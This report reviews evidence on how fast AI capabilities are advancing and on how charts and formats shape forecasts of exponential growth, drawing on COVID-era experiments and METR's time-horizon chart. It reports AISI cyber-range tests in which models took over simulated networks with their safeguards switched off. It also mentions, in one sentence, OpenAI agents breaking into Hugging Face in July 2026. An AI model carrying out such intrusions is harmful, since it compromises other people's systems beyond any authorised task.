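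### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump said that DeepSeek's release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed how competitive the AI race would be, and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI.

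Much of the alarm came from a reported training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report explained that this was an estimate based on the rental price of chips. It covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Someone who compared it with an American company's whole budget would have greatly overestimated DeepSeek's cost advantage.

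Later tests support the view that Chinese developers would remain close competitors. AISI found in 2026 that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, models that anyone can download had trailed by six to ten months. But in July 2026, a joint British and American test found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading US models.

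Trump and Sacks discussed who was ahead, and neither predicted how fast AI would improve. R1 was also evidence about the pace of improvement, because it showed that a second company had reproduced the reasoning approach within months. This suggested that the approach would spread quickly and that many developers would be able to improve it. Reasoning models then drove the acceleration in Epoch AI's data.

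### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users had hoped for a larger improvement, and within days commentators were asking whether AI progress had slowed. On 9 August, Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong. He pointed out that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking one another.

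That observation was about the distance between companies, which can be small whether they are all advancing quickly or slowly. It isn't evidence that AI had slowed down. Sacks was making a narrower argument against the idea that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind.

How large GPT-5's improvement seemed depended on which earlier model people compared it with. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4. But o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half. Although the step from o3 to GPT-5 disappointed some people, it corresponds to a doubling time of about 200 days, almost exactly METR's long-run trend.

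The lull that followed in Epoch AI's index had ended by mid-December 2025, and METR's time horizons kept lengthening. An official who concluded in early October that AI had levelled off would have had two months of nearly flat scores as evidence, but would have been proved wrong by the end of the year. Sacks's narrower claim has held up better, because companies have continued to overtake one another.

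### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI soon published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes the model as a step up at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at cyber tasks. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. On 12 June, the British government's case study on its cyber defences, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, still used similar language, crediting Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a "step-change".

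Mythos Preview did not remain exceptional for long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that within weeks AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level. AISI attributed such gains largely to general improvements in autonomy and programming rather than to hacking-specific training. Officials who understood this had reason to expect the same abilities in other companies' next models.

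The step was also large compared with the trend. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, much as METR does for software. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Over a year, those doubling times imply growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9 respectively. An official still planning with the November figure in April was using a five-month-old estimate that was already far too slow.

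### From a small network to the hardest one

AISI also tests whether AI can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, which it calls a cyber range. One of the two ranges it used in April imitates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system.

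| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts; failed at "Cooling Tower" |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Became the second model to take over the company network |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network and 3 of 10 on "Cooling Tower" |
| 1 December 2026 (report) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over AISI's hardest range in every completed run |

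The May results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The gap between 3 and 6 successes out of 10 is weak evidence that one version of Mythos Preview is better than the other, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time. The success at "Cooling Tower" is more informative, because no model had managed it before.

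In December, AISI reported on a much harder network, which it had secured without deliberately planting any way to break in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over this network, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did so without help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended.

These results came less than eight months after the first success on the small network. An official who read in April that AI could attack small, weakly defended systems had an accurate account of the evidence, but by December that account would have seriously understated what AI could do.

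AISI's April report also warned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for triggering alarms, so the results did not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. This caveat still applied after the score was out of date, because the December network was better secured but also had no one defending it. How the models would do against an active security team remains unknown from these results.

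A simple calculation helps explain why such results can change so abruptly. Suppose an attack requires 32 steps, and a model has the same independent chance, q, of completing each one. Its chance of completing the whole attack is q^32.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often try again. Still, the table shows how a seemingly small gain on each step can take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time. If reports cover only whether a model took over the network, readers will see no progress for a long time and then a sudden breakthrough. The number of completed steps gives earlier warning. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished the attack, already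 completed 16.

### Influence, timing and motive

When politicians discuss AI soon after a famous model is announced, the timing alone is not evidence that the model prompted the discussion. On 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, members of a House subcommittee discussed their fears about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes worries about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornographic images of real people, and military AI that might refuse to kill. All of these concerns are older than Mythos Preview.

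The IST survey has a similar problem. Several respondents said their timelines had shortened in recent months, and the survey opened about three weeks after the Mythos announcement. But GPT-5.5 came out in the same period, AI was constantly in the news, and the researchers had not questioned the same people before April. They can't tell which event, if any, changed someone's mind.

Officials sometimes name the event that prompted them to act. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two leading members of a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing on the incident, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite both responses. But neither request shows that anyone expected AI to improve faster than before.

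*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* examines ControlAI, a group that briefs British politicians on the risks of superintelligence and asks them to sign a public statement. Eleven MPs, including at least two signatories, later sponsored an amendment that would require a government report to consider superintelligent AI as a security threat. The briefings may have persuaded them, or they may already have been worried and therefore more likely to accept a meeting, sign the statement and support the amendment. To separate these explanations, ControlAI would have to choose at random which MPs to approach first, much as Schiff and Schiff did with their emails.

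Officials' statements may also reflect their policies more than their forecasts. Sacks took R1, which seemed to be a sudden advance by a rival, as a reason for less regulation. Seven months later, he took the clustering of models around GPT-5 as evidence against the fears that others used to argue for more regulation. The two arguments are compatible, and Sacks may well have believed both. But when someone draws similar policy conclusions from very different news, we learn little about how fast they expect AI to improve. The same goes for campaigners who would call for stricter rules after either release, and for security agencies that can cite a "step-change" to ask for a larger budget.

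Confidential surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. Respondents gain nothing in public from their answers, but 85% of those in the IST survey work on the risks or opportunities of AI, and people tend to think their own field is important.

Officials' actions are no clearer a guide to what they expect. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show what difference their choices would make. A minister who privately expects human-level AI by 2032 may therefore do no more about it than one who expects it in 2060.

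## Which ways of presenting growth lead to better forecasts?

People seem to forecast exponential growth best when they are told its doubling time and asked when it will reach a certain level. The best evidence for this is a Swiss experiment about an imaginary epidemic. Most experiments on how to present growth date from the spring of 2020, when governments wanted the public to understand how fast the coronavirus was spreading. None of the comparisons below used data on AI capabilities, so applying them to AI is conjecture.

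Many formats lead people to give higher estimates. That looks like an improvement when people start out too low, but a format that simply multiplied every forecast by the same number would have the same effect. Measured as a ratio, multiplying a forecast by k brings it closer to the outcome only if:

original forecast < outcome ÷ √k

A format that helps people understand growth should raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. A format that simply doubles every forecast improves only those below about 71% of the outcome. When growth slows, fewer forecasts are that low, and the format starts to make forecasts worse overall. Few experiments checked whether a format corrected both kinds of error. Some instead measured worry or support for a policy, which can change without anyone forecasting better.

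### Doubling times and dates

For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020 about a country with 974 infections. Without countermeasures, infections would grow by 26% a day, doubling every 3 days. With measures such as distancing, they would grow by 9% a day, doubling every 8 days.

Each student saw either growth rates or doubling times, and estimated either the number of infections after 30 days or how long the country would take to reach a million. The four groups had about 115 students each, none of whom studied science or engineering. The researchers asked them not to use calculators. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

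| Question | Correct answer | Students given growth rates | Students given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Infections after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Infections avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days until a million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
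| Days until a million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

In the fast-growth case, the quantity doubled ten times in 30 days. The median forecast implied about four doublings among students who saw growth rates and about eight among those who saw doubling times. Students who saw doubling times could divide 30 by 3 and then double ten times, whereas hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their head.

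Doubling times raised the median answer 17-fold when growth was fast but only threefold when it was slow, to slightly above the correct value, so they did more than push every answer up. Thirty days contain 3.75 periods of 8 days, and anyone who rounded this to four doublings would have answered about 15,600. Schonger and Sele also reported a much smaller bias with doubling times in their 2021 article.

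Students still found it hard to compare two rates of growth. Among those who saw doubling times, the median forecasts for fast and slow growth differed by 241,000 infections, but the median estimate of infections avoided was only 82,000.

Asking for a date seems to help even more, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. Someone who realises that a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings of three days each can get the exact answer, 30 days. The exact number of infections after 30 days was 997,376, and a student who answered 950,000 counted as underestimating growth. Errors also look smaller in days. A forecast that is two doublings short misses three-quarters of the infections but is only six days out.

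Luck may also partly explain the median answers of students who saw growth rates. These were 30, 90 and 60 days, so some students may have guessed in whole months. For students who saw doubling times, all three medians were exactly right, which is harder to explain by guessing.

Members of the public in LEAP gave a very late date for an AI time horizon of 8 hours, but they had to judge the future pace themselves. In an AI version of the Swiss question, people would work out how long a time horizon that doubles every 131 days takes to grow from 1 hour to 16 hours. The answer is four doublings, or about 17 months. People would probably do better on this question, but it assumes a constant doubling time, and experts also find it hard to forecast whether the doubling time will stay the same.

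### Warnings and small steps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes two other remedies, which Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested on Americans in late March 2020. In the first experiment, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the past seven days. Some first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine linear growth and that cases were doubling every three days.

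The warning made people's estimates more accurate by making them curve upwards more, as the real numbers had, though still not enough. These were estimates of past numbers rather than forecasts. The other participants did not learn the doubling time, so learning it may have helped more than the warning did.

In the second experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time of three days. One group estimated the number of cases on day 15. The other group first estimated the numbers for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, and its estimates for day 15 were 173% higher on average. Small steps had not helped in Wagenaar and Sagaria's pollution experiment, where people had to work out the growth factor for themselves. In this experiment, each step was exactly one doubling, so people only had to double the last number.

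Lammers and colleagues did not compare these final estimates with what happened, and perfect doubling would have given a forecast that was far too high. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) reports about 97,000 confirmed cases in the United States on 27 March. Five doublings would have brought this to 3.1 million by 11 April, but growth slowed, and even on 13 April the total was only 591,000. Raising a forecast by 173% makes it more accurate only if it was originally below about 61% of the outcome. We can't tell whether the steps made the participants' estimates more accurate without knowing those estimates and the date of the survey.

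Both the warning and the steps increased support for social distancing, but that isn't evidence of better forecasting. Better understanding also doesn't reliably change what people do. *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic* (Tranter and Vittert, 2020) surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States and found that those who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to practise social distancing.

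### Tables and graphs

Fansher and colleagues tested whether a format helps people forecast when growth slows. They showed Americans a mock news article with five roughly weekly totals of US coronavirus cases, and asked them to forecast the total 3, 6 and 9 days later. The figures appeared in a table, on a line graph or in the text. The first experiment used data up to 27 March 2020, when growth was close to exponential, and the second used data up to 7 April, when it was slowing. Each experiment had about 800 participants after exclusions. The accompanying table shows some of the average forecasts.

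| Last figure shown | Forecast for | Text | Table | Graph | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 5 April | 278,000 | 281,000 | 263,000 | 341,000 |
| 7 April | 10 April | 476,000 | 467,000 | 487,000 | 506,000 |
| 7 April | 16 April | 796,000 | 718,000 | 807,000 | 678,000 |

In forecasts nine days ahead, people who saw a table came closer to the actual number than people who saw a graph. Their forecasts were higher when both groups were too low and lower when both were too high, as we would expect if tables improved understanding. In a third experiment, 442 people saw one of the same two series, presented as data from a "hypothetical country". Tables again led to higher forecasts than graphs for the first series (by about 28,000 cases) and lower ones for the second (by about 20,000).

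But the advantage was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation in the first two experiments. The table group's forecasts for 10 April were the furthest from the truth. People who read the figures in the text did about as well as the table group in the first experiment but about as badly as the graph group in the second, so presenting growth as numbers doesn't always lead to better forecasts than a graph.

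Fansher and colleagues also had to exclude many participants. In the first experiment, 400 of the 1,198 people they recruited forecast that the cumulative number of cases would fall, which is impossible. The researchers departed from their planned analysis and call the results of the first two experiments exploratory.

In Timmers and Wagenaar's summary of earlier pollution experiments, people who saw tables also forecast exponential growth much better than people who saw graphs. But tables aren't better for every kind of data. Fansher and colleagues cite work by Harvey and Bolger in which graphs were better for data with a trend and tables for data without one. Tables may help with exponential growth because they show the numbers gaining digits. The first series ran 68, 319, 2,183, 19,367, 96,968, and on an ordinary graph its first three points lie almost flat along the bottom.

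In the first two experiments, people who saw graphs were slightly more confident, by about 3 points out of 100, even though their forecasts were worse. In the third experiment, the graph group was more confident only with the second series, while the table group was more confident with the first.

The March forecasts also show how trend damping can help. Cases had grown fivefold in the last week of the data, and continuing that trend would have given a forecast of about 770,000 by 5 April. The average forecasts, at 263,000 to 281,000, were much closer to the real total of 341,000, so a format that led people to extrapolate the trend exactly would have made their forecasts worse.

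### Reading, extending and worrying

Experiments on logarithmic axes seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers set different tasks, such as reading a value from a chart, continuing the line, or saying how dangerous the situation is. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) compared the first two tasks directly. In that study, 95 students in Lithuania saw imaginary daily infection counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

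| Task | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read Spain's infections on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's infections rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country the Czech Republic will resemble | 60% | 96% |

The students read values much better on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. In the first task, the point was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis, which is about 300. Many students said 500, as if the axis were linear.

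The last task was about the future. The Czech outbreak was following the same course as the Spanish one but had started later, so on a linear axis it still looked like the small Finnish one. Growth at the same rate has the same slope on a logarithmic axis wherever it starts, and with that axis nearly all the students saw that the Czech outbreak resembled the Spanish one.

The logarithmic axis did not make people's numerical forecasts noticeably more accurate, though. The correct forecast for the Czech Republic on day 10 was 640. The average answer was about 350 with a linear axis, too low by a factor of 1.8, and about 1,100 with a logarithmic one, too high by a factor of 1.7. The second average is estimated from the fitted difference between the groups.

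This helps to explain why two experiments seem to disagree about logarithmic axes. In Ciccione and colleagues' experiment, a logarithmic axis reduced people's underestimation of exponential trends. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), it made forecasts worse. About 2,000 US residents saw graphs of the country's coronavirus deaths up to 18 April 2020, when growth was slowing, and predicted what the total would be a week later.

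| Measure | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said which of two past weeks had more deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Average forecast for 25 April (actual total 54,256) | 63,429 | 71,250 |
| Forecast within the range the researchers called accurate | about 41% | about 30% |

*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), the researchers' own summary, gives the averages and the shares of correct answers, and the last row follows from their fitted model. People who saw a linear axis already guessed too high on average, and the logarithmic axis raised the average further. If logarithmic axes tend to raise people's guesses, they will improve forecasts that would otherwise be too low and worsen those that would otherwise be too high.

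Romano and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored on the higher number at the top of the logarithmic axis. The axis labels may also matter. A reader of their summary pointed out that the logarithmic chart had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, whereas the linear one had a label every 10,000. The forecast also covered only one week, over which even exponential growth looks nearly straight.

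Not every experiment found higher forecasts with a logarithmic axis. In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) asked 266 people to forecast real coronavirus cases in four countries, and 403 people to forecast cases in an imaginary one. Average forecasts did not clearly differ in either experiment, though forecasts that were too high were more common with a logarithmic axis in the first and less common in the second. Forecast errors were larger with a logarithmic axis, but not in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which they argue kept obvious outliers in the data.

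Ryan and Evers asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double. Those who saw a logarithmic axis did no better than the others, although such an axis should make growth rates easier to compare, because the steeper line is growing faster. Of another 265 people who answered questions about what a logarithmic axis is, only 43% could identify its main feature.

The axis affected people's sense of urgency more consistently. Those 265 people rated how fast cases were growing and how dangerous the situation was, on scales from 1 to 7. People who saw a linear axis averaged 5.3 for growth and 5.85 for danger, compared with 4.5 and 5.67 for those who saw a logarithmic axis. Ryan and Evers also showed some people a video of less than two minutes, meant to correct this effect, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

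Romano and colleagues found that people who saw COVID-19 deaths on a logarithmic axis expected more deaths but were less worried, though the difference in worry was clear only after adjusting for other factors. On a logarithmic axis, the curve flattens as the growth rate falls, even while thousands of people are dying every day. A Canadian study, *Logarithmic vs linear visualizations of COVID-19 cases do not affect citizens' support* (2020), found that the choice of axis had no effect on support for confinement. The axis can therefore change how people feel about growth without changing their forecasts in the same direction.

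### Doing the calculation for people

People who struggle to calculate compound growth can be given the result, as lenders do when they disclose an annual percentage rate. Goda and colleagues tried this with retirement savings in a field experiment with nearly 17,000 University of Minnesota employees. Some employees received brochures that projected how much extra saving would add to their retirement income. On average, they raised their annual contributions by about $85 more than employees who received nothing.

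The experiment measured saving rather than forecasting, so it doesn't show that anyone understood compound growth better. Someone who adopts a projection is as accurate as the person who made it. Adopting a projection works well for loans, because the contract fixes the interest rate and the lender can calculate the cost. But projections of retirement income depend on an assumed rate of return, and projections of AI capabilities depend on an assumed doubling time that has changed considerably since 2019.

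People may also ignore a projection. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, the closest equivalent with AI, the experts' dates had little effect, but participants saw only a date, without the reasoning behind it. A projection that starts from a measured value and states its doubling time might persuade more people, and would at least let them see what they disagree with.

### Practice, feedback and lessons

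Practice seems to help a little. About half of the participants in Fansher and colleagues' second experiment had taken part in the first one ten days earlier. Between the two experiments, errors fell more among these repeat participants than among people who took part only once, although the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The improvement was larger for people who saw graphs. The researchers had not told participants how accurate their first forecasts were, but anyone who followed the news could have found out.

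Feedback after every chart didn't remove trend damping in Harvey and Reimers' first experiment. People who forecast AI get far less practice. A legislator who makes a forecast for the end of next year waits more than a year for one result and may have forgotten the forecast by then.

Lessons can work faster. After their first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed the students two slides explaining the chart, along with a version that had more labels and gridlines. The students then answered the same questions again. Among those with a linear axis, the share who saw that the Czech Republic would follow Spain rose from about 61% to 93%. Their average forecasts for day 10 also improved:

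| Students | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign languages | 282 | 406 | 640 |
| Computer science | 414 | 615 | 640 |

The computer scientists ended up close to the correct value, while the language students were still far too low. The computer scientists also improved much more at reading a logarithmic axis. Their share of correct answers on the first task rose from 35% to 89%, compared with a rise from 50% to 58% among the language students. A lesson that works for people with mathematical training may therefore do little for most legislators or journalists.

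Melnik-Leroy and colleagues did not include a group that answered twice without the lesson, so some of the gain may come from the second try. The better labels may also have helped. Because the students saw the same data again, the experiment doesn't show whether they could apply the lesson to a new chart, or whether they would start expecting exponential growth where there is none.

### Showing more than one future

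All the formats so far lead to a single number. If growth might continue or slow down, a good forecast needs a range, which a chart could show by shading an interval or drawing several forecasts side by side. Padilla and colleagues tested such charts with 1,299 people in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (2022), using real forecasts of coronavirus deaths.

People trusted a chart more as it showed more forecasts, up to about six to nine, after which adding more made little difference. But they trusted simple charts most, including those with a single forecast or a shaded 95% interval. The 95% interval was also the most likely to lead people to predictions that didn't match the actual trend. People trusted the interval nearly as much when it was labeled 50% or 25%, so they were probably paying little attention to the probability.

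Trust is a poor measure of success, because a chart of uncertain forecasts ought to make people less sure. To test whether these charts improve calibration, researchers would have to ask people for their own ranges and check how often the outcomes fall inside them. They would also need some cases where growth continued and some where it slowed. A chart with one line for each possibility might do well on that test, since it gives people a reason to widen their range instead of just moving it up.

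### Formats compared

| Format | Effect | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time instead of growth rate | More accurate for both fast and slow growth | No |
| Asking for a date instead of an amount | Median right or nearly right when people knew the pace | No |
| Warning that growth speeds up | Partly corrected estimates of the past | No |
| One estimate per doubling | Higher estimates; accuracy unknown | No |
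| Table instead of graph | Slightly more accurate overall, whether people guessed too low or too high | No |
| Logarithmic instead of linear axis | Worse reading of values; often higher forecasts; less sense of urgency | No |
| Projected value | Slightly higher savings; forecasts not measured | Partly: experts' dates alone had little effect |
| Practice or a short lesson | Some improvement, more with mathematical training | No |
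| Several forecasts on one chart | More trust, up to a point; effect on calibration unknown | No |

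## How well do current charts and scales of AI progress inform non-experts?

The best current charts give non-experts a dated record from which to judge the pace of AI progress, something headlines lack. Most misreadings concern what the vertical axis measures. Press coverage contains many examples, but no published experiment appears to have tested any of the charts, scales or reports below on lay readers, so what people will infer from them is largely conjecture.

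### METR's time-horizon chart

The best-known chart plots METR's time horizons against the models' release dates. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes investors studying it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the US senator Bernie Sanders. The journalist Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

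Copies such as *AI Doubling Rate* let readers switch between a linear and a logarithmic axis, and the choice greatly changes how the same data look. On a linear axis, the step from about 5 to about 12 hours in February 2026 is taller than the whole rise from 2019 to the end of 2025. If the chart is 16 centimetres high and ends at 16 hours, GPT-4's 4 minutes is less than a millimetre from the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, the February step is about a fifth as tall as the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

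Readers of the linear chart may therefore think that AI barely improved until 2025 and then improved very quickly, while readers of the logarithmic chart may see a straight line and find nothing remarkable in it. In the coronavirus experiments, people read values less accurately on a logarithmic axis and felt less urgency. We don't know which axis leads to better forecasts of AI.

The shape of a chart is useless without labels. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, describes a bar chart that Musk posted in August 2026 with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars run from July 2023 to July 2026 and are still close to zero around November 2024, but the chart has no vertical axis, so Novak couldn't tell whether they represented spending, data centres or benchmark scores. Any quantity that keeps doubling looks flat and then steep on a linear axis,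 wherever the chart ends, so the shape alone doesn't show whether the doubling takes three months or three years.

### Hours of whose work?

The time horizon measures, in hours, the human labour that AI can replace, but many people take it to be how long an AI system can work by itself. The Star's article explains the measurement correctly, but introduces it with the question of how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck". In January, METR (2026) published a list of clarifications by one of the chart's main authors, which addresses this mistake first.

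Confusing an agent's time horizon with its running time can mislead people in either direction. Someone who watches an agent finish a task in twenty minutes may conclude that METR's figure of several hours is exaggerated. Someone who hears that an agent ran all night may conclude that its time horizon is at least eight hours, although it may have been doing one short task after another. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because the work could be split among a thousand people.

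### 50% or 80% success

A system with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knows which tasks such a system always completes can get far more out of it than the average suggests, but without that knowledge has to check everything.

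METR also publishes time horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. In the formula from the first section, where β is the fall in log-odds each time the task length doubles, the difference is:

80% time horizon = 50% time horizon ÷ 2^(1.39 ÷ β)

With the illustrative β of 0.8, the 80% time horizon is a bit less than a third of the 50% time horizon. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) estimates its 50% time horizon at 12 hours, and the analysis implies an 80% time horizon of little more than one hour, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.4.

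News reports often omit the success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week. Readers of the headline could easily assume that the models succeed nearly every time. METR's clarifications, by contrast, note that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A reliable figure for 99% success would require about 300 varied tasks of each approximate length, and METR has only about 230 tasks in total.

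Either threshold works for judging the pace of progress, because METR finds very similar trends for both. The 80% figure is more useful to a reader deciding what to entrust to AI today, though it still allows one failure in five.

### "5,000 times more capable"

Journalists and researchers have also treated the time horizon as a measure of general ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, "AI is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the same trend, at 80% success, to 2030 and concludes that AI will then be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. The paper adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

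Even on METR's own tasks, a factor of 5,000 would be a ratio of task lengths, equal to about 12.3 doublings. Multiplying GPT-4's 50% time horizon of 4 minutes by 5,000 gives about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. A system that can do two-month projects is far more useful than one that can do 4-minute tasks, but the data don't show that it is 5,000 times more capable.

Other units give different multiples for the same improvement. Each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a constant factor that depends on β. Over 12.3 doublings, the odds would rise about 19,000-fold if β is 0.8 and about 140-fold if it is 0.4. METR's author also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI system might need human help half as often, but the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

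A lay reader may take "5,000 times more capable" to mean that AI will do 5,000 times as much of the economy's work, or may dismiss the trend because the number sounds absurd. "From 4-minute tasks to two-month projects" describes the same projection in terms people can picture and dispute.

### What the error bars mean

METR draws a vertical bar through each point to show the uncertainty. On its original set of tasks, it estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The clarifications say it is unclear whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

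The error bars come from repeatedly redrawing the tasks at random and recalculating the time horizon, so they mainly reflect how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to use, and they leave out other choices. METR's March analysis found that excluding the publicly available tasks lowered the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Changing all its results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes lowered the time horizon to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's scores. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks, so removing them made the curve steeper.

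METR also revises points on its chart after publishing them. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about 3.5 hours, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. Someone who remembered GPT-5's original figure and compared it with the new figure for Opus 4.5 would see growth by a factor of 2.3 in three and a half months, which implies a doubling time of about three months. Comparing the new figures for both models gives a factor of 1.5 and a doubling time of about six months.

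The newest points on a chart attract the most attention and are the least certain. The Decoder reports that METR's measurements above 16 hours are too unreliable for exact comparisons or extrapolations. Readers may not notice this uncertainty, since people in Padilla and colleagues' experiment seemed to pay little attention to the probability on an interval's label.

### From software to other work

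*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, specifies even in its title that it covers software. But Marcus complains in *The latest AI scaling graph* that people on social media promptly extended the result to tasks in general. Time horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. According to METR's clarifications, those for mathematics are close to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times lower. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes.

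The software tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are old, but the difference between tidy and messy work has persisted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

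Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the time horizons Naam estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 33 is about 22 months of progress. If real work were following the same trend with a delay, the chart would still be a good guide to the pace of progress.

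Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at office work than METR's doubling time suggests, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That would be a serious problem for anyone who applies the doubling time to such work. However, the comparison covers only a few months, its benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch index rather than measured by METR, and critics told Naam that some of the OpenAI employees' tasks may have been impossible. METR has found exponential trends in several other fields, though mostly on tasks that a computer can score. The pace of progress on messy work is therefore much less certain than on software tasks.

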